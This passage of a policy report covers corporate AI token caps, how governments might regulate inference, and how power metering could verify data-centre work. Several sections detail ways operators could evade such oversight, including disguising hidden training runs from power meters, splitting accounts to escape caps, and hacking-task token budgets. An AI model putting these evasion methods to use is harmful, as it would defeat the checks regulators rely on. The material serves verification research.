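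Uber applies its cap to each tool separately, so an engineer who reaches it in Claude Code can switch to Cursor. This encourages people to try several tools, but the ceiling on total spending rises with every tool the company adds.

Other employers set caps by seniority or type of work, according to SemiAnalysis, which talked to more than 50 corporate customers and also found flat caps of $250 or $500 a month. Job titles may be a poor basis for setting caps. At JetBrains, an engineer's role, team and management status together predicted token use worse than assuming that everyone used the average amount. Past use was a much better predictor, but basing next year's budget on it gives people a reason to spend all of this year's.

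Domino Data Lab, a software company, set each employee's AI budget according to the value it expected from their use, and employees can approve their own overspending (IT Brew, *A survival guide for your AI bills*). The advertising agency Brainlabs moves staff to a higher tier only after a department head has reviewed what they produced, according to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. This review ties spending to results but takes up managers' time.

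When projects fund model use, as at Accenture, the bill goes to someone who can compare it with what a client pays. But this discourages work that has no project yet. In the JetBrains survey, 59% of those asked what value the week's AI work had created named experiments and learning that had "not yet brought tangible value". Such work would struggle to get project funding.

Making a cheaper model the default makes it the easiest one to use but still lets employees choose another. Microsoft made OpenAI's models the default for its internal coding and cut its spending on Claude by more than a third, according to Business Today's *AI is changing how you work*. It also set 30 June as the last day for staff to use Claude Code, so employees' choices explain only part of the drop. A cheaper model can also cost more per finished task, as noted earlier.

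Pooling lets light users' unspent credits cover heavy users. Before June, each Copilot user had a separate allowance. Now a company with 100 business users has $1,900 of credits to share. If ten engineers use $100 each and the other 90 use $5 each, the total is $1,450 and nobody has to stop, whereas separate $19 allowances would have stopped the ten engineers. But a few people can drain the pool for everyone, as happens when several agents share one budget, so GitHub also lets administrators set limits for individual users and departments.

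Employees also respond to a cap by using tools it doesn't cover. SemiAnalysis found workers who draft in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which does not count towards their token budgets, and switch to Claude or OpenAI's Codex for harder work. This may be a good use of a cheaper tool, but it can also shift spending to another budget without reducing it.

### When the provider runs short

Providers also ration use when they lack the machines to serve everyone or when a flat price does not cover the cost of heavy use. In the week before it announced usage-based billing, GitHub tightened its individual Copilot plans and stopped businesses from buying subscriptions online, to protect reliability. It also paused new sign-ups for several plans, according to Neowin's *It's official* (2026). GitHub said it would loosen the usage limits once customers paid by use, which would reduce "the need to gate heavy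 users".

The change also ended Copilot users' option to continue on a cheaper model after exhausting their allowance. They now have to stop unless their employer pays for more.

Users of Grok Bot, an agent service that SpaceX launched in August, complained that they had used up their weekly allowance days early. Elon Musk replied in November that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to Freedom Bunker. Individuals who reach such a limit can often buy a bigger plan, but large customers cannot always buy more capacity. Google restricted Meta's access to its Gemini models because Google was short of computing capacity, according to Business Today, and Meta then asked its staff to use tokens more efficiently. Google's own researchers sometimes have to queue for computing time, Bloomberg reported.

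### What happened to the bills

Uber gives the most detailed account of falling costs. Mills reports that Uber's weekly agent requests have grown 9.4-fold since February, while its total AI spending has been stable since April. The cost of 1,000 requests to the same model has fallen by nearly 34% from its April peak. At that lower cost, the same spending would pay for only about 1.5 times as many requests, so the rest of the growth must have happened before April or come from requests to cheaper models.

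Uber says it sends small tasks to cheaper models, limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens of context, and shows engineers the running cost of each session. It also keeps cached prompts for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often leave a session idle for more than five minutes. Mills does not list the $1,500 cap among these measures. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the same order, trying shorter context, caching and cheaper models before capping engineers' use. But Uber compiled these figures itself, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was hard to connect the rise in AI-written code with useful new features for customers.

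Falling prices probably did more than caps to steady companies' AI bills. Token spending by customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, jumped 42% in July but grew only 1.5% across August and September. In October it rose 1.65% while the average price per token fell 21%, so token use must have risen by about 29%. The top 1% of spenders cut their monthly spending per employee from $7,976 to $7,205 in August, but it reached a record $10,199 in October. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the slowdown mostly to price competition between the leading AI companies. Ramp's data lean heavily towards fast-growing technology firms.

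Lower prices also loosen any cap set in dollars. At Ramp's average price of $1.15 per million tokens in March, $1,500 bought about 1.3 billion tokens. At September's $0.68, it bought 2.2 billion. An employer that left its cap unchanged would have allowed each employee about 70% more tokens.

Surveys give a less consistent picture. The consultancy Capgemini found that 59% of large companies were spending more on AI than planned, and a fifth exceeded their budget by more than 30%, according to etailment's *Tokens werden billiger, KI bleibt aber teuer* (2026). ITPro cites a survey by the software company Cloudera in which nine in ten organisations had reduced AI use because of token costs. Capgemini and Cloudera both sell services to companies trying to manage AI. Cloudera's result is hard to reconcile with the rising token use among Ramp's customers, unless many companies cut some uses while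 expanding others.

Accounts of how staff respond come mostly from managers. An executive at Roast, a marketing agency that has capped tokens since March, told Digiday that the limit had stopped some people from using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software does better. Matt Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group warned in Bloomberg's report that restricting AI just as employees learn to use it could be counterproductive. Mint reported that some Apple employees feared the lower allowances were an early sign of layoffs.

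## Could governments regulate AI by limiting or tracking inference?

A company can cap its employees' model use because it pays the bills and controls their accounts. A government that wanted to limit or track inference across an economy would depend on records held by the companies that run the models. Current AI laws mostly use training compute, rather than inference, to decide whether a model needs closer oversight.

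### Why the rules count training compute

Regulators measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the multiplications and additions that chips perform. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53, a transparency law for large AI developers, combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with one based on revenue.

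*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains why regulators chose to measure training compute. For years, models trained with more compute became more capable in a fairly predictable way, so regulators could use compute as a proxy for risk. A threshold let them single out a handful of models and leave the rest of the industry alone. The measure is also practical because a developer can calculate it before releasing a model, and running the model does not change it.

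### How extra inference gets around a threshold

Users can get better results from a model without training it further. They can let it reason for longer, have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or run it as an agent. Ord estimates that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. An earlier version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb, with all quantities in powers of ten:

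effective training compute = actual pre-training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. If it uses 10,000 (10^4) times as much inference, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. By the same rule, it needs about 27 times as much inference to match a model at the EU threshold and about 720 times as much to match one at 10^26. These factors are rough, and they rise to 100 and 10,000 if the multiplier is 0.5, the low end of Ord's range, instead of 0.7.

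Scaling inference this far is too expensive to do widely. At $25 per million output tokens, a 300-token answer costs less than a cent, and an answer that takes 10,000 times as many tokens costs $75. Nobody would pay that for every chatbot reply, but a criminal might pay it for one working attack. Ord therefore expects the first problems to come from people who use very large amounts of inference on a few important tasks.

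Many techniques also stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, but Ord notes that developers keep raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the rest are at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The result matters because a developer can monitor and block users of a model it hosts, but not people who download an open model and run it themselves.

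Training compute leaves out other gains besides inference. Goemans and colleagues also discuss tools and software built around a model, and special assets such as classified data. As an example of tools, they cite Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep was the first agent based on a language model to find a previously unknown security flaw.

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap* (2026), identifies two further problems for regulators. Safety tests run with a fixed amount of inference may not show what a model can do with more, and hidden reasoning makes a model's decisions hard to audit. Even reasoning that auditors can read does not reliably show how the model reached its answer. *The Inference Gap* proposes tests that account for the inference budget, and keeping records of a model's reasoning when companies use AI in regulated applications.

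### Training compute as a first filter

The thresholds still have some use despite these arguments. Ord points out that a model trained with a lot of compute also improves with more inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known gains from tools came from systems built on leading models, and they want other measures to complement model regulation, not replace it. They worry that more people will be able to reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the leading models remain the most capable.

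A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Ansari says the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls roughly threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years, and a model with that capability would fall below the American threshold even without extra inference. Ansari concludes that thresholds work as a first screen but cannot regulate what happens after training.

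Adding inference to the threshold would create a different problem, because a model's training compute is the same for every user but its inference compute depends on how each person uses it. The same model could be below the threshold for a student and above it for a laboratory that runs it for a week on one problem. The Forethought essay describes this as the difference between regulating dangerous objects and regulating dangerous uses.

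Ord considers two other fixes. Regulators could keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to make good use of extra inference. This would cover the right kind of model but make the boundary less clear. They could also rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but SB 53 does not allow this.

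The current thresholds that trigger developers' duties do not address inference, as Ansari says, but some of the duties do. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice, which spells out what developers of the most advanced models must do, requires them to take inference compute into account.

### What a test budget hides

If regulators judge models by their capabilities, the result depends on how many tokens the testers allow. Li and colleagues' power-electronics agent did far better when they doubled its token limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that token budgets also affect how well models perform at hacking, at much larger scales.

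| Test | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | 10 million or more | About 8% of tasks were solved only at this level, some only with up to 50 million |
| Public software-engineering tasks | Raised from 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Length of hacking task that models can complete | Raised from 2.5 million to 50 million | Doubling time fell from 67–91 days to 40–50 days |
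| Attacks on simulated networks | 100 million | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit |

The third row comes from The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so testing with a small budget understates the progress from one model to the next. At the midpoints of those ranges, six months of progress would make the tasks about five times as long when measured with the small budget and about 17 times as long with the large one. A regulator who saw only the small-budget figure would expect to have much more time to prepare.

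A single score can also hide declines on individual tasks. According to The Decoder, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of the tasks, so testers cannot assume that a newer model can do everything an older one could.

A bigger token budget does not help find a model's limits if the tasks are too easy. With only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours. The test therefore could not measure the task length at which the models would start to fail. The simulated networks are harder, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better still on them with more than 100 million tokens. But they lack security features that real companies have, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

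Large token budgets make testing expensive. An attempt that uses 50 million input tokens at $5 per million costs $250, or about $25 if nearly all of the input comes from the cache. Running 100 tasks five times each would cost $12,500 to $125,000, excluding output tokens. An attacker with a single target pays for only one or a few attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

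Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, since no budget is large enough to show the model's limit. A tester could then report success rates for an attacker with $100, $10,000 and $1 million. Goemans and colleagues also recommend testing models again after release, because users find better ways to run them. They suggest using the trend at smaller budgets to forecast the effect of more inference, but accept that developers will still not foresee everything.

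### What providers can already track and block

Ansari reviewed twenty ways to govern inference to establish which of them a regulator could use now. The review's ratings draw on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026.

| Purpose | Mechanisms | Already in commercial use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | 6 | 4 | Token counts, account identity, region where a request is served |
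| Verifying records | 7 | 4 | Signed tool calls, reports of capability tests |
| Restricting use | 7 | 7 | Rate limits, output filters, suspending a customer |

Fifteen of the twenty are therefore in commercial use in some form. Providers built most of them for billing, abuse prevention and managing capacity, and Ansari stresses that the rating covers only the underlying technology. A token count good enough for an invoice may not satisfy a regulator who suspects the provider of lying. The five not yet in use include hardware attestation of which model answered a request and energy monitoring for each request.

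Ansari also rated each of the 20 mechanisms against people who might try to evade it. Thirteen were adequate against users with few resources, 6 against users with moderate resources and 3 against highly capable users, such as intelligence services. Seventeen were inadequate against a state that runs models itself, and the other 3 gave only partial protection. A state with its own servers and a copy of a model does not need a commercial provider, so the provider's meters, filters and limits do not apply.

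One of the three partial ratings looks too high. Ansari says rate limits would have some effect on such a state because it would still have to use a commercial platform to operate at large scale, but a government with enough data centres of its own would not need one.

The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater independently checked how ready 7 of the 20 mechanisms were, agreeing exactly on 5 and differing by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. With so few mechanisms, changing a single rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13. Nobody re-rated the table of adversaries. But the finding about states hardly depends on the scoring, because states can avoid the providers altogether.

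Despite these gaps, inference may be the only stage that many governments can regulate. Few countries host the training of leading models, but nearly all have people and companies that use them. Ansari notes that much of the world has no effective leverage over any other stage.

### Reporting large inference use

A reporting rule could work like the training thresholds, requiring providers to tell the government about any customer whose use passes a set level. Providers already count every customer's tokens. But when a customer rents machines and runs its own model, the cloud company sees only how long the chips are busy, so it would first have to establish that the work was inference. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), says that training and inference currently leave different traces on the hardware but may become harder to tell apart.

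A reporting threshold would be difficult to set. Uber's monthly cap for one coding tool buys about 2.2 billion tokens at September's average price. Some of AISI's hacking tasks need 50 million tokens, about 2% of that. A threshold low enough to catch such an attack would produce a report on almost every heavy user of a coding agent. Goemans and colleagues are also unsure whether misuse would need enough inference to stand out. Reporting is better suited to industrial-scale use, such as a company running thousands of agents around the clock.

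Customers could stay below the level by dividing their work among several accounts or providers. Those running an open model on their own hardware would not appear in any provider's records. Ord adds that inference, unlike training, is easy to spread over many small sites, so it is harder for governments to track by watching the largest data centres. Some networks split a single request among machines with different owners.

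Like a customer, a regulator would depend on the provider's token count. The regulator would have to watch for a provider that understates the count to protect a large client, whereas customers worry about overstatement. Comparing the provider's reports with its invoices would reveal tokens that it billed for but did not report, but would miss unreported use of a model for the provider's own purposes, which produces no invoice.

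Monthly token totals reveal little about individuals, though a company might not want its competitors to see them. The loss of privacy is much greater if officials want to know what the tokens were for. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to the surveillance of communications and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws, including the EU's, would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

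### Identifying customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Researchers have proposed similar "know your customer" rules for cloud companies that sell the compute for advanced AI. Ansari regards banking as the closest model for regulating inference because both involve huge numbers of small transactions that pass through a limited number of companies. The banking rules took about thirty years to develop and now cover more than 200 jurisdictions, and regulators adjust the reporting thresholds over time.

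Inference providers have taken some steps in this direction by requiring accounts and keeping logs, and Anthropic asks for identity documents in certain circumstances. Google's cloud service keeps prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, regardless of the developer's own data retention policy. But an account with a payment card attached reveals much less about a customer than a bank's checks do, and Ansari does not count it as full customer identification.

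A provider that checks only its direct customers will not identify people who use its models through resellers, such as the "shadow APIs" described earlier. A rule could require resellers to identify their own customers, but the resellers most likely to matter would be those that ignored it. Open models also fall outside identification rules, and Ord expects these rules to become less effective as more companies become able to supply inference.

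Identifying users greatly reduces their privacy because it links their real names to everything they ask. People discuss illnesses, legal problems and political opinions with chatbots, so a leak or a police demand for the records could do serious harm. Goemans and colleagues cite a think tank's view that identification rules for cloud companies would conflict with privacy law. They also doubt that monitoring customers' content on the scale required would be legally or commercially viable. Their employer would be subject to such rules, but they mention several technical obstacles as well.

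Combining signals could reduce the number of customers whose logs staff have to read. Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of whom are planning attacks, and uses a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would have to investigate about 10,000 innocent customers. If they investigated only flagged customers whose use had also jumped unusually, and 2% of the innocent ones met that test, the number would fall to about 200. Goemans and colleagues propose roughly this, except that staff would not read the logs if the activity fitted a verified customer's known business. The method would miss attackers who kept their use steady.

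### Capping use

A government could require providers to limit how much inference each customer may use. Providers already enforce rate limits, and Ansari notes that they could change the limits without building anything new.

A cap on each customer would do little to prevent a single dangerous act. A 300-token answer that used 10,000 times the normal inference would take 3 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what even Anthropic's lowest standard rate limit allows in a month. Any cap low enough to stop it would also stop ordinary programmers. Caps are better at limiting the total amount of work AI does. Ord points out that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of a model at once. A cap on a provider's total inference would have a similar effect, whoever the customers were.

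The unit of the cap would influence which models people chose. A cap in tokens would encourage customers to use the largest model they can afford, since a token from a small model counts as much as one from a large model. A cap in FLOP or accelerator time would favour small models, but the provider would have to divide the use of shared machines among customers. The comparison of energy bills showed that different rules for dividing use can give very different results.

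Customers could avoid a cap by opening more accounts or moving to another provider. With a limit of 100 million tokens per account, ten accounts would allow a billion. To prevent this, providers would have to compare customers' identities, which would probably require a shared database. Keeping a running total for each account takes away little privacy, but making the cap hard to evade takes away almost as much as full identification would.

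Inference could also move abroad. Ansari finds that providers can restrict inference to a region, but that their records show where they received or routed a request, not which chips processed it. A treaty could help countries set similar limits, although each would still have to enforce them on its own providers.

### Taxing tokens

Governments could use the same billing records to tax tokens, although a tax is not among Ansari's twenty mechanisms. The provider would add the tax to the invoice, as shops do with sales tax, and the tax office would need only the provider's totals. This makes a tax the least intrusive of the four instruments, but also the least likely to stop a determined attacker. At $1 per million tokens, an attacker would pay $50 in tax on a 50-million-token hacking attempt.

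A tax would have more effect on large volumes of low-value use, but its size would depend on which tokens were taxed. The 50-call agent priced earlier used 2.55 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 were new, at a cost of $1.73. A tax of $1 per million on all the input tokens would add $2.55 and more than double the cost. If the tax covered only the new tokens, it would add 10 cents.

A flat tax per token would also fall unevenly on different models. At April 2026 list prices, a tax of $1 per million output tokens would have added 4% to the price of Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% to that of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Because developers decide how to divide text into tokens, they could also lower their customers' tax by designing models that use longer tokens. A tax proportional to price would avoid both problems.

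Falling prices could quickly cancel a token tax's effect on demand. A tax of 47 cents per million tokens would only have offset the drop in the average price that Ramp's customers paid between March and September. Companies with enough work to keep their own machines busy could avoid the tax by running open models on them, since no provider would bill them for tokens. A tax on chips or electricity would be harder to avoid this way, but it would also cover training and much computing that has nothing to do with AI.

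### Compute used in AI research

Developers also use inference to improve their own models. Ord describes a method in which a developer gives a model extra inference to improve its performance, trains a new model to match those results without the extra inference, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way through 29 million games against itself. Its final version had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, about the level of a professional, when it did not. Ord wrote in October 2025 that it was not clear that the method would work for language models.

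Customer records would not show a developer's use of its own models. Of the 60 ratings that Ansari gave for developers as possible evaders, 45 were "not applicable", since most of the mechanisms deal with a model's outside users. According to Ord, inference used to train a model counts towards the EU Act's training threshold, but the Act requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the EU market. On that reading, a company could greatly improve its internal models without outsiders knowing. But Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the Act also covers internal use, with narrow exceptions.

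The strictest of the recent proposals to slow AI development also relies on training thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that the agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare runs above 10^22 FLOP and seek approval for them. These limits do not count the inference that agents use when they write research code or analyse experiments. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP if it had 10,000 times as much inference.

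Ord suggests that companies disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them in the near term, but he does not propose metering research either. Goemans and colleagues also address capability, calling for better measurement of how much inference and tools add to what a model can do.

A developer could nevertheless count the inference its own research uses. It could log its agents' calls, as JetBrains does, and label them by project. The labels would be the weak point, because an agent that speeds up the software for serving customers may also speed up the next training run, and the developer would decide which project to count its calls under.

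## What does energy accounting add to the oversight of large data centres?

A developer that runs agents for its own research decides how to count and label their calls, but it has less control over the record of the electricity they use. Every call draws power whether or not a customer pays for it, and at a large site both the operator and the electricity company meter that power. The meter reading therefore includes work that appears on no customer's bill, such as training runs, the developer's own agents and any use that a provider leaves out of its reports, but it gives only one total for everything in the building.

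### How many tokens a site can produce

Take a site that draws 100 megawatts and has a PUE of 1.25, so that 80 megawatts reach the computing equipment. If the servers use 1 joule per token, the most they can produce in a day is

80,000,000 joules per second ÷ 1 joule per token × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.9 trillion tokens

The result depends entirely on the energy per token. The table uses figures from different studies, which do not all count the same equipment.

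| Joules per token | Most tokens per day | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 trillion | Illustration |
| 0.35 | 20 trillion | Projection for a 65-billion-parameter model with two energy-saving techniques |
| 1 | 6.9 trillion | Close to Luo and colleagues' busy chat server |
| 3.5 | 2.0 trillion | The same 65-billion-parameter model without the techniques |
| 10 | 0.69 trillion | Illustration |
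| 58.4 | 0.12 trillion | Luo and colleagues' coding agent, running alone |

*Position* reports that China was processing about 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026. At 1 joule per token, that would take about 20 such sites running at full power. The true number of sites is probably lower, because token totals usually include input tokens, which need less energy than output tokens.

This ceiling can expose a provider that claims too many tokens, but a regulator is more likely to worry about one that reports too few. Suppose a provider reports that the site produced 3 trillion tokens for customers in a day. At 1 joule each, those tokens would account for 43% of the energy that reached the computers, and the rest might have gone to a secret training run, the developer's own agents or idle machines. At 2.3 joules each, they would account for all of it. To tell these cases apart, the regulator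 would need to know the site's energy per token on that day, and the operator holds that information.

### How much hidden work fits under a power reading

Rules on training count arithmetic operations instead of tokens, but the energy per operation varies too. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work an operator could do before its energy use exceeded what the declared work might require. They assumed that the meter was accurate and that the declared work took place, and let the operator choose everything else.

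On one Nvidia A100 chip, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules. Most of that range came from the number format, since arithmetic on 8-bit integers uses far less energy than arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. The values being multiplied made a further difference of nearly a factor of two. An inspector has to allow for the expensive end of the range, so an operator can run its declared work cheaply and spend the difference on hidden work:

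hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Suppose the inspector knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows its energy to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The operator can hide the most when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The limit on hidden operations is then 1.16 times the number the chip could perform in the whole period using 16-bit numbers. The limit can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the limit falls to 0.66.

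These limits probably overstate the danger, because they assume that each hidden operation uses the least energy measured. That minimum came from multiplying zeros, which is useless for training. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as honest work. The limit fell to 5.9% only when they added several restrictions, including letting the inspector rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions.

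Even a gap of 5.9% could hide a banned training run at a large site. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the proposed superintelligence agreement, would use 300 to 600 megawatt-hours at 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The site's 80 megawatts would supply that in four to eight hours, so the run would add about 1% to a month's electricity use. Real training needs more energy than the bare arithmetic, but even five times as much would add only about 5%.

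### Telling training from inference

Frequent power readings also show a pattern over time. In training, the chip runs the model forwards, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. Its power drops briefly during the update because it is mostly waiting for memory. Inference involves only the forward pass, so it doesn't have this drop.

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at high power and then pause to exchange results, in sync and about once a second, so the whole site's power rises and falls regularly. Inference servers add and remove requests at every step, so their power varies less regularly.

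Four studies tested whether an inspector could use these patterns. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use. An operator who controls the software could falsify these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe and chip with a different detection method. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that reads a whole site's power.

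| Study | What it measured | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings, on 9 GPU models | 98.2% of workloads classified correctly | 43% to 87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% classified correctly | 48% to 88% of training caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | Nearly all training flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |
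| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site power | At least 96% of training caught in five minutes | 27% caught in five minutes, 87% within a day |

In Gargiulo and Kulp's test, the hardest disguise to detect mixed decoy inference with LoRA, a kind of training that adjusts only a small part of the model. The updates were so brief that the classifier often missed them. The extra rule tested for the dip in power during an update. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator who used one would need more chips or more time.

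Kimpson's method needs no examples of training. The inspector records the chip while it does its declared work, and a program later flags anything that looks different. In a day of recordings, the program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, half of them within three seconds of the start. But the operator may be able to corrupt the original recording. The program set its alarm threshold from 340 five-second samples, and adding 18 samples of training made it miss one kind of hidden training. It still flagged ordinary training, so testing it with that would not have revealed the problem.

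A site meter is easier to install than a probe on every chip, but Kimpson and colleagues found that it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%. Electricity bills use much longer intervals, so they would not show the rhythm.

The best way to hide training from the site meter was to vary the amount of work in each step. One version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows, but a longer test caught 87% of such runs within a day. A small language model trained with these irregular steps needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality.

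Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Their model of training power rests on published measurements, but they built the model of inference power themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They also did not test the case where an operator installs batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out the rhythm in power use. Some operators may install batteries anyway, because large swings in power cause problems for the grid. An inspector could respond by placing a meter between the batteries and the chips.

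False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other workloads as training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips per check at a site with 100,000 chips running inference. Kimpson's program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if it were typical, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. A site meter with a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows over a longer period, which reduced false alarms to about one per thousand days of simulated monitoring.

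Training and inference may also become harder to separate. The site method detects a regular cycle, so it can mistake large scheduled batches of inference for training, and it does not cover training in which the chips work out of step. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and then updates its weights according to their scores, could blur the difference further. If some machines only generate answers, their power draw should look like that of ordinary inference. If the same machines also update the weights, the result would resemble the mixture that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. These are predictions from how the method works, since the four studies concentrated on more conventional training.

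### Power readings in international agreements

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists energy monitoring among 12 ways to check whether countries are complying with an agreement. Inspectors would compare a data centre's electricity use with the amount its reported activity should need. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari adds that infrared images could reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. He or she considers power monitoring ready for detecting large computing sites, but not for identifying AI training without other evidence.

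*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding version, in which inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on trusted computers to confirm that it happened as claimed. They would then estimate the power that all the declared work should have used and compare it with readings from their own sensors. Rerunning work also helped lower the limit on hidden work to 5.9% on the A100, so the two kinds of check support each other.

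Power sensors are part of one of the six layers of checks in this plan. The others are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues designed the layers to work largely independently, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They limited the plan to projects that use thousands of chips for months. They expect that states could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Engineers still need to develop tamper-proof server enclosures for the sensors and better estimates of how much power a given job should use.

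*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that energy readings for a whole data centre are ineffective if other power-hungry computing runs there. It suggests requiring AI companies to use separate data centres and estimates that countries could arrange this in one to two years. Those data centres would still contain both permitted and prohibited AI work.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models, and even users' text. A government may therefore refuse to let a rival attach sensors to its chips. A site meter that takes a few readings a second would presumably reveal much less, but it would also make work easier to hide.

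### What operators have to report

Current reporting rules are much less detailed than these proposals. Under the EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report to a European database every year. The figures they report include total electricity use and the amount used by the computing equipment, which is enough to calculate PUE. They do not separate AI from other computing or one customer's use from another's.

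The EU's AI Act covers models rather than buildings. Llopis-Garcia (2026) explains in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* that developers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can obtain this documentation, but customers have no right to it. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change this duty.

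It is unclear whether the duty covers the energy used to run a model. Llopis-Garcia reads it as mainly about training, because it appears in a list of information about the model's development and lets the developer estimate energy from the computing resources used. But the text refers to the model's energy consumption without limiting it to training, while other parts of the Act mention training explicitly when they apply only to it. The European Commission can still specify how developers should measure energy consumption. Even if the duty covers running the model, an annual total would not show how much of the model's use came from the developer's own staff.

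In the United States, the executive order that set the 10^26 training threshold also required cloud companies to report very large computing clusters. The requirement was based on the speed of the chips and their network connections, not electricity use. After President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the federal government turned to speeding up data centre construction, partly through an order that eased federal permitting.

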